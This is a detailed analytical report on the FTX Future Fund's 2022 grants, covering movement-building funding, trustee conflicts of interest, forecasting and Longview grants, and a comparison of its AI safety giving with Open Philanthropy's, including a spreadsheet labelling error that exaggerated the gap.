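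The Future Fund outspent the previous two years of everyone else's giving only on Maule's narrower definition. A wider count, revised in July 2023, puts movement funding at $19.9 million in 2020 and $51.1 million in 2021, a total of $71 million. It includes previously undisclosed gifts from private donors, and part of the money for charity evaluators such as GiveWell and for research institutes that helped establish longtermism as a field. It attributes $43 million to the Future Fund in 2022, about 60% of that two-year total.

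The fund was still a very large new donor. On the wider count, movement funding rose by $90 million between 2021 and 2022, to $141.1 million, and the fund accounted for almost half of the increase. Only Open Philanthropy gave more. But these figures count all of the fund's commitments as paid, and some organisations that received money kept it in reserve in case FTX's estate asked for it back.

Other donors did not replace the Future Fund's money afterwards. A reader of the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that grants for the movement fell by 21% between 2022 and 2024. The update leaves out the Future Fund, so the loss of its grants is additional to that fall.

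### How much of it was indirect spending on AI and biosecurity

Money alone can't produce AI safety research if too few people want to do it. Thomas Kwa's research grant works out at $150,000 a year. The fund could have offered the same to hundreds of others, but in 2022 there weren't hundreds of people ready to take it. A student group might introduce someone to the problem, a conference might lead to a job, and a shared office might help them find collaborators, so on this argument a funder that cares about AI safety should pay for all three.

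Funders reasoned this way. The FTX Future Fund (2022) wanted to help outstanding students, academics and professionals leave their current work for problems important to the long-term future. Open Philanthropy counted its own grant to Atlas as part of its work to expand the community reducing global catastrophic risks. It also called for outreach projects, hoping to draw "highly capable people" into work on the long-term future over many years.

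The argument fits some grants much better than others. Lightcone spent much of its FTX money on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish and argue, so most of that grant could reasonably count as AI spending. Giving What We Can's members can donate to any cause, and the fund's description of the grant mentions neither AI nor pandemics. The Centre for Effective Altruism falls in between, and its grant is larger than all the others in the table combined.

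| Part of the $44M counted towards each cause | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20M | $30M |
| A tenth to each | $24M | $34M |
| A quarter to each | $31M | $41M |
| 40% to AI, 15% to biosecurity | $38M | $37M |

Indirect spending could therefore easily have been worth more to AI than any single AI grant. It would put AI ahead of biosecurity only if AI's share of the $44 million exceeded biosecurity's by about 23 percentage points. That is possible, given how many of the movement's students were interested in AI, but the fund published nothing that would show whether it happened.

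There are also good reasons to discount such spending. Some of the people who pass through a programme would have entered the field anyway. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing participants with similar people who didn't attend, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. One local group used a grant to pay an organiser for about a year, and a forum user from the group reported a few more events but no noticeable growth. One group proves little, but volunteers had been doing much of this work for free.

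Recruitment also creates a need for more money later. The $13.94 million for the Centre would have paid for about 93 years of research at Kwa's rate. If the Centre had used it to persuade 93 people to spend a year on AI safety, somebody would still have had to pay them. That may have seemed a minor problem when the fund talked of spending $1 billion a year, but it became serious after November.

The fund's staff also had doubts about the balance. In their June report, they hoped effective altruists would propose work that was "less meta and more object-level". Object-level work deals with a problem directly, as a vaccine trial does, while meta work supports the people or organisations that do it. The staff wrote this about the open call, even though only 19% of its money had gone to the movement and to talent, compared with 40% of the money in their own grants. They may have turned down many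 meta proposals, or thought that existing movement organisations deserved support but that few new ones were needed.

### Ties between the fund and its recipients

Beckstead and MacAskill, two of the four people on the fund's original team, were trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism. *NY Times on the FTX implosion's impact on EA* quotes a New York Times article by Nicholas Kulish, which reports that MacAskill had co-founded the Centre and chaired its British board, while Beckstead chaired the American one. Both also advised Longview. The fund's two largest grants with named recipients went to these two organisations. Together, the grants were worth $28.9 million, or 22% of everything the fund had approved by June.

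Atlas may have had a similar connection, because Open Philanthropy sent its own grant to Atlas through the Centre. If the Future Fund did the same, organisations tied to the two men stood to receive 26% of the money.

Kahn raised the same concern in Fortune and asked Beckstead and the fund's advisers for comment, but none replied. On the EA Forum, one commenter thought the criticism was misplaced, because donors often sit on the boards of charities they support and can make sure the money is well used. Another, Aaron Chang, asked what a foundation employee should do when choosing between two possible recipients if they are a trustee of one. That person has a legal duty to act in the charity's interests, so they should leave the decision to somebody else.

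Chang quoted the policies of two large American foundations. When a colleague has a conflict, the MacArthur Foundation requires a disinterested person or board to decide on the grant, and the colleague may not vote or work on it. The Gates Foundation tells employees who are trustees of a possible recipient to take no part in the decision at either organisation. Its policy is less strict about advisers without a vote, which makes the tie to Longview less serious than the tie to the Centre. Neither foundation's policy would automatically have ruled out the Centre's grant, but under either one Beckstead and MacAskill should have stayed out of the decision.

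It isn't known whether they did. Staff screened regrants for conflicts of interest, but that check did not cover the grants to the Centre and Longview, which were staff-led. The fund's usual procedure required a second staff member's support and an independent review. But only two of the original four, Aschenbrenner and Ramakrishnan, were not trustees of the Centre, and the staff did not mention the overlap in their June report or say who had approved the grant. The staff also had little independent supervision, since the FTX Foundation's board consisted of Ellison, Wang and Singh.

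The Centre would have been an obvious candidate for a large grant even without these ties. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which records grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $26 million for it in March 2022. But that isn't a fully independent endorsement. The movement was so small that the people who knew an organisation best often helped run it, and Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team responsible for movement grants, had joined the Centre's British board in 2019.

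Zabel said that a separate grant paid for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that the Centre's parent charity bought in April 2022 as a conference venue, and that none of the money was FTX's. Some forum users also suspected that FTX had paid for it. The charity had committed to the purchase in November 2021, three months before the Future Fund opened.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the only official investigation, examined the recipient, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, which is the Centre's British parent. It found that because two trustees had roles at the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund, it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. The charity had given trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The two trustees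 with FTX roles resigned during the inquiry.

Even so, the regulator found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money or of a trustee acting against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) quoted this finding in its response. The finding is a fair defence of the charity, but it doesn't clear the Future Fund, because accepting $13.94 million was in the charity's interests. Critics questioned whether the fund would have offered as much to an organisation its leaders didn't help run, and the regulator had no reason to investigate that.

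## Epistemic institutions, Longview and the smaller areas

By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had approved about $38 million for areas other than effective altruism, talent programmes, biosecurity and AI. Of this, $15 million was for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants, and it is not publicly known which causes most of that money was for. Another $8 million was for Epistemic Institutions, mainly forecasting, and the five smallest areas shared about $14 million. In July the fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, but the charity did not accept it. That grant would have nearly doubled the total for Epistemic Institutions.

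### Epistemic institutions

Regrantors recommended 12 of the 21 grants and investments in this area, for $4 million, and the other nine came through the open call, for $3 million. The fund's staff found none of them. Allowing for rounding, the total was between $7.5 million and $8 million.

Eleven commitments with named recipients fit here better than anywhere else. They total $6.2 million, about four fifths of the area's money.

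| Recipient | Amount | Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting | $2M | Regranting | A paid team of forecasters |
| Manifold Markets | $1M | Regranting (investment) | A play-money prediction market |
| Sage | $700,000 | Open call | A trial forecasting platform and a paid team |
| Manifold Markets | $500,000 | Open call | A prediction market for charity |
| Public Editor | $500,000 | Regranting | Labelling errors in news articles |
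| Global Guessing | $336,000 | Open call | Forecasts about the war in Ukraine |
| Good Judgment | $300,000 | Open call | Forecasts for ten Our World in Data charts |
| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Open call | Collecting the views of academic experts |
| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $200,000 | Regranting | Squiggle, a language for making estimates |
| Confido Institute | $190,000 | Regranting | An app for sharing forecasts within a group |
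| Nathan Young | $182,000 | Open call | A website for writing forecasting questions |

All but two of these, Public Editor and Apollo, were mainly about forecasting or estimating probabilities. Those nine commitments come to $5.4 million.

#### Forecasting teams and markets

The Swift Centre, in London, was to hire a director and a team of expert forecasters. They would predict trends in Our World in Data's charts and answer other questions relevant to the long-term future, with an emphasis on explaining their reasoning. A probability alone is hard for a government or charity to use. For example, if a forecaster puts the chance of a new pandemic within ten years at 20%, a health ministry also needs to know whether better laboratory safety would change that figure.

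In a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted in *Future Fund*, the writer guessed that a regrantor had decided good forecasting teams were worth creating. He also thought the FTX Future Fund had turned to regrantors because it couldn't spend its money fast enough. That seems wrong, since the fund started a pilot with 20 regrantors when it opened in late February.

Manifold lets people bet on future events with play money, which they can't cash out. In a typical prediction market, a share pays a fixed amount if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share that pays 100 points trades at 30, the price implies about a 30% chance that the event will happen. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can buy, which pushes the price up. Play money gives people less reason to research a question carefully, but it lets a company run thousands of markets without the legal restrictions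 on gambling.

The fund supported Manifold twice. It invested $1 million in the company on a regrantor's recommendation. Through its open call, it also gave Manifold $500,000 for a market in which successful forecasters would direct donations to charity. The two channels could evidently lead to the same people, even though the fund had set them up partly to find projects it didn't know about.

Sage planned to pay forecasters to answer questions that would help researchers working on important problems. The open call did somewhat better than expected on only one of its six aims, which was to attract new, interesting and large proposals from effective altruists. Staff named six applicants as examples, and four of them were forecasting projects (Sage, Manifold, Global Guessing and Young's website).

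The Good Judgment grant came to $30,000 per chart. Staff thought their published list of project ideas had played a major role in shaping both this project and Apollo, which planned to put expert opinion from many academic fields online for free. The open call therefore produced these two projects partly by advertising what staff already wanted.

Public Editor combined people's judgments with machine learning to mark misinformation and faulty reasoning in popular news articles. Its success would depend on readers trusting the labels, which is harder to test than the accuracy of a forecast.

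#### Why a longtermist fund paid for forecasts

A funder trying to protect the long-term future has to compare catastrophes that have never happened. Its choice between spending the next million dollars on pandemics or on AI depends partly on how likely each is to cause a catastrophe, and when. Better estimates could improve every other grant and might also help governments prepare.

A funder can learn whose judgment to rely on by checking forecasts against outcomes, a test that expert commentary rarely gets. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen.

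Most of the questions that matter to longtermists will take decades to settle. A forecaster can check a prediction about next year's child mortality and learn from any mistake, but cannot do the same for a prediction about civilisation in 2100. Skill at short-range forecasting may carry over only partly to long-range questions. The fund's grants were for testing whether forecasting could be useful, and there was little evidence in 2022 that better forecasts would change what powerful people did.

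#### The $7.5 million for Our World in Data

When the fund offered Our World in Data $7.5 million, it had already committed money to two teams that would forecast the charity's charts. The grant would have been almost four times the Swift Centre's.

| Basis | Epistemic Institutions | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June report | $8M | $132M | 6% |
| June report plus Our World in Data | $15.5M | $139.5M | 11% |
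| The same area total, against the likely total on 1 September | $15.5M | $210M | 7% |

The 11% share is the best measure of that one decision's effect, because it adds the same $7.5 million to the area and to the total. Epistemic Institutions would have overtaken Empowering Exceptional People and come close to "Other". AI's share would have fallen from 15% to 14% even if the fund cancelled no AI grants. The 7% figure is too low as an estimate for September, because it includes everything the fund had approved over the summer in other areas but only one new grant in this one.

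The charity's accounts support its director's statement that the trustees rejected the money. Our World in Data belongs to the British charity Global Change Data Lab, whose total income in 2022 was £1,784,746, according to the Charity Commission's *Global Change Data Lab*. The fund's offer was worth about £6 million at the time, more than three times that income.

Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023) lists four grants totalling £1,287,015, including one from the Gates Foundation but none from FTX. Most of the charity's other income was £391,956 in donations from unnamed donors, so even a first instalment from the Future Fund could have been only a small part of the $7.5 million. In 2022 the trustees also adopted stricter rules on checking donors, and by September 2023 they listed "cryptocurrency funding risk" among the charity's main risks.

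Without the rejected grant, the area's total returns to $8 million and its share to 6%. The Swift Centre and Good Judgment could still have made their forecasts because Our World in Data publishes its data for anyone to use.

### Longview and the "Other" category

The fund put 17 commitments worth $16 million under "Other". Longview's grant made up 94% of the money, and the other 16 commitments averaged less than $100,000. One of these may have been a $200,000 investment in Anysphere, which was building a private, encrypted messaging service that didn't clearly fit any of the fund's ten named areas. Anysphere later became known for the AI coding tool Cursor.

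Longview was to use its $15 million for grants on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist issues. Global priorities research is the academic study of which problems most deserve money and effort. Staff called the grant "another experiment with regranting", this time through an organisation instead of individuals.

By that description, the fund delegated more of its spending than its table shows. The table lists Longview's money as staff-led because staff chose Longview. Counting it as regranting would raise the regranting total from $31 million to $46 million, or 35% of the June total, and reduce staff-led grants from $73 million to $58 million.

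#### Why the final division is unknown

When the fund gave $500,000 to a laboratory, the published description usually showed which problem the money was for. When it gave money to Longview, the fund recorded only that grant. Longview would then choose the final recipients, perhaps months later, and could combine the money with gifts from other donors. Unless Longview published who had funded each of its grants, an outsider could not trace the fund's money to the final recipients.

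Counting the Longview grant by how it was spent could change the smaller areas' totals substantially. If Longview had used $10 million for nuclear weapons policy and the fund had counted that under Great Power Relations, the area's total would have risen from $2 million to $12 million, ahead of Empowering Exceptional People. If Longview had instead spent the $10 million on global priorities research, the total for Research That Can Help Us Improve would have risen from $1 million to $11 million. Either use would be consistent with the fund's description of the grant.

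The money is also easy to count twice. Anyone adding up nuclear policy grants from several funders' lists would have to leave out either the fund's $15 million or the grants Longview made with it.

#### What is known about Longview's spending

The best clues come from Longview Philanthropy's nuclear security programme, which started in December 2021, before the Future Fund opened. Longview expected to make up to $10 million in grants at first, and more if it found enough good projects. It entered the field because the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security, was leaving.

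MacArthur's share in recent years was roughly $28 million to $36 million (54% of $51.9 million by one count, 45% of $81 million by another). Even if Longview had spent its whole $10 million in one year, it would have replaced only about a third of that.

By the spring of 2022 Longview had committed $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly to develop and promote policies that would make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Longview did not say who provided the money. The Council also had $400,000 from the Future Fund for its work on biological risks. If FTX money also paid for the nuclear grant, the Council's work would appear under two categories in the fund's figures, with the $1.6 million listed under "Other" in Longview's name.

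In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Longview added a note that the programme's budget was undecided "as we seek new funders". Longview had probably been relying on the Future Fund for much of the $10 million. The EA Forum page *Longview Philanthropy* lists only $500,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's commitment, but it does not cover private donors.

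No similar figures are available for global priorities research or the other issues, and how much of the $15 million Longview received is unknown. According to the examiner's findings quoted by Open Philanthropy, FTX's estate tried to recover the largest donations first, so any large payment to Longview would have been an obvious early target.

### The five smallest areas

The remaining areas had 39 commitments between them. Together they received about $14 million, slightly less than Longview alone.

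| Area of interest | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Growth | 5, for $5M | 1, for under $1M | 3, for $2M | 9, for $7M |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 7, for $1M | 3, for under $1M | 3, for $2M | 13, for $3M |
| Great Power Relations | 3, for under $1M | 3, for $1M | none | 6, for $2M |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 2, for under $1M | 1, for under $1M | 1, for $1M | 4, for $1M |
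| Space Governance | 5, for under $1M | 2, for under $1M | none | 7, for under $1M |

#### Economic growth

The clearest example in this area is $500,000 for Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, to study long-term economic growth for two years. The area may also include the fund's $1 million investment in Confirm Solutions, the clinical trials software company, and $480,000 for the Institute for Progress, a think tank working on skilled immigration and pandemic prevention. Those three total $1.98 million, which roughly matches the staff's three commitments worth $2 million, but this could be a coincidence.

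Most of the money in this area was for regrants, and almost none of the recipients are known. The July list has no regrant clearly about economic growth. The closest are $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to work on immigration and AI policy, and $75,000 for events on immigration and national security at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even if both belonged in this area, at least $3.4 million in regrants would still have no named recipient. For its size, this area is much harder to check than AI or biosecurity.

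#### Values, war and research

The fund committed $160,000 for Cecil Abungu, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, to write a book on longtermist ideas in the history of African thought. The book fits the Values and Reflective Processes area well, since people in other traditions may have had different reasons for caring about distant generations.

Two grants clearly concern relations between states. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, was to receive $388,080 for a postdoctoral researcher and two assistants to study how international orders affect the probability of war. The Stimson Center's South Asia programme was to receive $250,000 to find and carry out measures that could reduce conflict between India and Pakistan. Both grants probably came through the open call. The third open-call grant in this area may have been $820,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm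 Governance, which works with the United Nations on existential risks. The three grants would then total $1.46 million, which rounds to the reported $1 million.

The one staff-led grant for research to improve the fund's own decisions was probably the $700,000 to Rethink Priorities, which studies how to do the most good. That amount rounds to the $1 million in the table. If this was the grant, it made up about half or more of that area's money.

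#### Space governance

Only one named grant clearly fits Space Governance. Konstantinos Konstantinidis was to receive $85,000 for two years of research on disruptive space technologies, nuclear risk and future space-based weapons. The area's other six grants have no obvious match on the July list.

Staff described some of their areas, including space governance, as "very exploratory". They had hoped that publishing a few ideas would prompt interesting proposals, but they got fewer than they wanted. The open call received more than 1,700 applications and led to two space governance grants.

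The fund did not publish applications by area, so it is unclear whether few people applied or many applied with weak plans. Regrantors found five space governance projects, more than the open call did, but all seven grants totaled less than $1 million.

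## Comparison with Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2022

Open Philanthropy awarded between $72 million and $78 million for AI in 2022, depending on which grants count. The Future Fund had committed $20 million to AI by the end of June and perhaps $32 million by the start of August. Over the same months, it gave AI roughly half to two thirds as much as Open Philanthropy. One reader of both funders' records concluded that summer that the Future Fund had given ten times as much as Open Philanthropy, because a faulty database download omitted most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants.

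### Open Philanthropy's total

An early copy of Open Philanthropy's public grant records lists 47 grants for 2022 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". They total $72,272,227, and the six largest account for 71% of that.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Awarded | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment projects using deep learning | $14.5M | April | Varied |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $13.3M | March | Four years |
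| Redwood Research | $10.7M | August | 18 months |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2M | November | Not stated |
| Center for a New American Security | $4.8M | July | Three years |
| Rethink Priorities | $2.7M | March | Not stated |

The largest entry, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, combines grants to 24 recipients. All had answered a public call for applications, and most were university researchers. Some were to study interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside a neural network, and others were to study truthfulness or better ways of using human feedback. The Future Fund also committed $380,000 to one of the 24, Gabriel Recchia.

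The MIT grant was for Neil Thompson's research on trends in AI and computing and their effects. Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. The grants to Rethink Priorities and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, were both for AI policy.

The 47 grants had a median of about $309,000 and an average of $1.5 million. These figures are close to those for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023, which had a median of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million, so the 2022 list doesn't look badly incomplete.

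The copy gives only one label per grant and omits the Technology Policy Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy filed under both AI and biosecurity. The fellowship trained people in policy and placed them in government offices and think tanks. It cost $2,869,940, and including all of it brings the AI total to $75.1 million. Counting half would be fairer, since some of the fellows worked on pandemics, but the difference is small.

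Open Philanthropy also changed some of the amounts afterwards. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* now lists $16.6 million for that programme, $2.1 million more than before, still dated April 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5.1 million for the think tank, after a revision in April 2024. Open Philanthropy reduced a grant to AI Safety Hub by about $31,000, and its later lists include two AI grants, for $75,000 and $19,200, that are missing from the early copy. It also relabelled a $58,000 grant for a university course from the effective altruism movement to AI.

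| What counts | Open Philanthropy's AI total for 2022 |
|---|---|
| The 47 grants in the early copy | $72.3M |
| With the Technology Policy Fellowship | $75.1M |
| With later revisions and additions as well | $77.7M |

The $72.3 million is the best figure for comparing months, because it comes from a single list that dates every grant. The $77.7 million is a better estimate of what Open Philanthropy eventually committed in grants dated 2022. A large AI grant could still be missing, since the early copy also lacks the $26 million that Good Ventures lists for the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2022.

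### The ratio between the two funders

| Comparison | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy | Future Fund as a share of Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $20M | $42.4M | 47% |
| March to June only | $20M | $38.7M | 52% |
| January to July | $32M | $47.7M | 67% |
| Future Fund to 1 August, Open Philanthropy for the full year | $32M | $72.3M | 44% |
| The same, with the fellowship and revisions | $32M | $77.7M | 41% |

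The first two rows are the most reliable, because the $20 million comes from the Future Fund's own accounts and the Open Philanthropy figures are sums of dated grants. The January to June comparison includes two months of Open Philanthropy grants from before the Future Fund opened on February 28. Excluding them changes little, because they total only $3.6 million for AI.

McAleese's $32 million is less certain. With the safer figure of $30 million, the January to July ratio would be 63%.

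Comparing the $32 million with Open Philanthropy's full-year total understates the Future Fund's AI grantmaking, because the $32 million covers only five months of grants. If the Future Fund had kept committing about $5 million a month to AI until it closed in November, it would have reached almost $50 million, or about two thirds of Open Philanthropy's total for the year. That is the same as the ratio for January to July.

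The two funders also supported different kinds of work. Half of Open Philanthropy's AI money in the first six months was for policy, forecasting or research on AI trends, including the whole MIT grant. The other half, about $20.7 million, was mainly for technical research and training. Of the Future Fund's named AI grants, only about $1.5 million was for the same kinds of policy and forecasting work, leaving about $18.5 million for other AI work.

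In four months, the Future Fund committed nearly as much to technical work and training as Open Philanthropy did in 2022, if Ought's $5 million counts as technical research. Without Ought, the Future Fund's figure drops to $13.5 million, or 65% of Open Philanthropy's. Some of the Future Fund's small unnamed grants may also have been for policy, but they are unlikely to change the result much.

#### AI as a share of each funder's giving

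Open Philanthropy recommended more than $650 million in grants in 2022, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* by Alexander Berger, then its co-chief executive. AI's share was therefore at most 11% to 12%, compared with 15% to 19% at the Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy had a much wider remit than the Future Fund, so this comparison may overstate how much keener the Future Fund was on AI. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities, mostly for global health, which the Future Fund did not cover.

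Open Philanthropy put a considerably larger share of its longtermist money into AI in 2022 than the Future Fund did. Berger reports that about 30% of Open Philanthropy's money up to 2022 had gone to longtermist areas. At that rate, its longtermist grants in 2022 would have totaled about $195 million, and the $75 million for AI would be 38% of them. The true share could be lower, because Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending grew that year. But even if longtermist grants had reached $300 million, AI would have received a quarter of them, still well above the Future Fund's share.

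### How one funder came to look ten times as generous

In the summer of 2022, a commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, Maule's compilation of grant records, broke down the year's longtermist grants by cause. They took the Future Fund's figures from its June report and Open Philanthropy's from a file downloaded from its grants database. That file listed $26.2 million under "Longtermism", $14.4 million under biosecurity and only $1.8 million under AI.

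The commenter concluded that the Future Fund had given "10x more" to AI. The $1.8 million was a single grant, for a fellowship supporting 11 machine learning researchers over five years, while the Future Fund had made 76 grants. The commenter suggested that the two funders might differ so much because the Future Fund made quick decisions and wanted to learn as much as possible from a wide range of grants. Both points about the Future Fund were true, which made the wrong figure more believable.

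Maule replied that the file was misleading. Open Philanthropy's labels were nested, with AI as one part of longtermism, and a grant could have both labels on the website. The downloaded file included only one label per grant, so any grant listed there under "Longtermism" was missing from the AI total. Maule's example was a March 2022 grant of over $13 million, which can only be the one to MIT.

Adding back the MIT grant alone would have raised Open Philanthropy's AI total from $1.8 million to $15.1 million. The Future Fund's total would then have been about a third larger than Open Philanthropy's, instead of ten times as large. If every AI grant that Open Philanthropy is now known to have awarded by the end of June is counted, the Future Fund's total was less than half of Open Philanthropy's.

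Even with correct labels, the file would have understated Open Philanthropy's AI grants. It listed $28 million under AI and longtermism together, but at least $3 million of that was for Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated science videos, so at most $25 million was for AI. Open Philanthropy had awarded $42.4 million in AI grants by the end of June, so at least $17 million had not yet appeared in the file. A reader who sorted every grant by hand that August would still have thought the two funders were almost level.

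*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022), a study of how the grants had changed over time, had already noted the labelling problem. Grilo did the study as part of a paid work trial at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Only three grants in the downloaded file had the AI label, whereas the website showed 107. Grilo used the website's labels and mentioned the mismatch in a footnote.

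The commenter could have caught the error without knowing how the database worked. A single AI grant in eight months from the largest funder of AI safety should have looked suspicious. Checking that the total included two or three large grants the funder was known to have made would have taken a few minutes and exposed the problem.

Open Philanthropy published its grants late, so any comparison made in the summer of 2022 would have favoured the Future Fund. Maule added a more prominent warning about the labels to his spreadsheet after the exchange.

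### What else distorts the ratio

#### Grants for several years

Open Philanthropy recorded the full value of a grant in the month of the award, even when the money was to last for years. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* spreads the $13.3 million over four years, or about $3.3 million a year. Good Ventures lists Redwood's grant as lasting 18 months, or $7.1 million a year.

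Seven of the 47 grants are known to last more than a year. Counting only the first twelve months of each would reduce Open Philanthropy's AI total from $72 million to about $52 million. The Future Fund's $32 million would then equal 61% of that total instead of 44%.

This correction favors the Future Fund too much, because the Future Fund also made multi-year grants, such as the one for three years of salaries at the Federation of American Scientists. A proper count of 2022 spending would also include that year's share of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, such as the 2021 grant of about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Counting each grant in full in the year it was made mainly makes the totals for individual years unreliable. For example, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants fell to about $46 million in 2023, but recipients were still spending money from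 2022.

#### Grants to the movement

Both funders supported AI safety indirectly through organisations that they classified under other causes. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million in September 2022 and classified none of it as AI. The Future Fund probably didn't classify its own $2 million for Lightcone as AI either. Open Philanthropy classified $250,000 for an AI safety office at Harvard as AI, but not $8.9 million for a shared workspace in Harvard Square.

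By the end of June, Open Philanthropy had awarded about $57 million for building the movement, including the $26 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Future Fund had approved $44 million for the movement and for talent programmes. If a quarter of each sum counted towards AI, Open Philanthropy's AI total for the half-year would be about $57 million and the Future Fund's $31 million. The Future Fund's total would rise from 47% to 55% of Open Philanthropy's, because the two were closer in their support for the movement than in their direct support for AI.

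Open Philanthropy's totals for this kind of work have also grown since. The early copy lists $3.1 million for Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, which paid people to run student groups. Open Philanthropy later listed $6.8 million for the fellowship.

#### Money that never arrived

Roughly $90 million of the Future Fund's commitments probably went unpaid, but it is unknown how much of that was for AI. If AI groups received half of the $32 million committed to them, that would be $16 million, or 22% of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI that year.

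Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, and it promised in November 2022 to honour its existing commitments. A dollar on its grant list was therefore much more likely to reach a researcher than a dollar on the Future Fund's. The 47% and 67% ratios are based on what the two funders decided to give. The ratio for what AI safety groups could spend must have been lower.

### Whether Open Philanthropy replaced FTX's money

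If Open Philanthropy took over grants that the Future Fund had promised, adding the two funders' totals would count the same support twice. Open Philanthropy's total would also be higher than it would have been without FTX's collapse.

In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (November 2022), Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for about a month and said it would have to raise its standards because more projects would be competing for its money. It would keep making urgent grants and would consider FTX's grantees alongside everyone else, but it did not promise to replace all the funding they had lost. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's own available assets lost almost half their value over 2022.

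Readers disagreed about how much it should do. One thought many of the stranded projects did not deserve another year of support and suggested three-month grants to help people move on. Another proposed asking the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since they had already done much of the assessment.

Despite the pause, Open Philanthropy dated nine AI grants, worth a total of $10.9 million, to November. More than half of that total went to the two largest groups known to have received FTX money.

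#### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside the $1.25 million it received from FTX. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a two-year grant to ARC for the same amount. ARC has since returned the FTX grant to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

Open Philanthropy's grant to ARC very likely replaced the FTX money, given the matching amount, the date and ARC's remark that other supporters would fill the gap. The grant's description does not mention FTX, however. Open Philanthropy had given ARC only $265,000 in March, so it might have given more later in the year anyway, though probably not that exact sum.

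#### The Center for AI Safety

The evidence on the Center for AI Safety is weaker. Open Philanthropy's November grant to the Center was about as large as the one the Future Fund had probably promised, but FTX had already sent the Center the $6.5 million that PYMNTS reported. The Center therefore had no obvious shortfall unless it expected to return that money or was waiting for more.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center another $4 million in April 2023, which suggests that it wanted to provide regular support. It could have been considering the November grant before FTX ran into trouble. The collapse may have made the grant larger or quicker, but the grant was not necessarily a replacement for FTX funding.

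Open Philanthropy gave the Center a further $1,433,000, partly for prizes at NeurIPS 2022, a large annual machine learning conference. The Future Fund had promised $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the same conference, so some of Open Philanthropy's grant may have covered prizes that FTX could no longer pay. The grant is not among the 47, so it does not affect the 2022 total.

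#### The effect on the total

Two smaller grants also look like replacements. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) $100,000 in November, the same amount the Future Fund had promised. In December, Open Philanthropy gave $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize, for which the Future Fund had promised $250,000.

| Grants left out | Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI total | Future Fund's $32M as a share |
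|---|---|---|
| None | $72.3M | 44% |
| ARC | $71.0M | 45% |
| ARC, BERI and the Inverse Scaling Prize | $70.9M | 45% |
| Those three and the Center for AI Safety | $65.7M | 49% |

Replacement grants could therefore have inflated Open Philanthropy's total by up to about $6.6 million, or 9%, nearly all of it because of the Center for AI Safety. They don't affect the comparisons for January to June or January to July, because Open Philanthropy made them after FTX collapsed.

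The AI total may leave out other replacement grants. Open Philanthropy opened a separate programme for Future Fund grantees who had lost money, and Berger lists it under support for the effective altruism movement, so a grant to an AI researcher through that programme might not have been counted under AI. Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell sharply in December, to only $1.3 million, which also suggests that it did not take over most of the Future Fund's AI grants that year.

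### The same sums at today's scale

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, now spends far more on AI. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations for the field).

| Year | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M |
| 2025 | $351M |
| 2026, expected | over $1 billion |

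In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, eleven times McAleese's estimate for the Future Fund's AI grants. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than the Future Fund had approved for all causes by June 2022.

The new figures cover slightly different work from the old AI label. They include fieldbuilding, much of which Open Philanthropy classified under the effective altruism movement in 2022, and they may leave out some AI policy. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants for AI and for the movement together came to about $174 million. Funding therefore grew somewhere between twofold and almost fivefold from 2022 to 2025.

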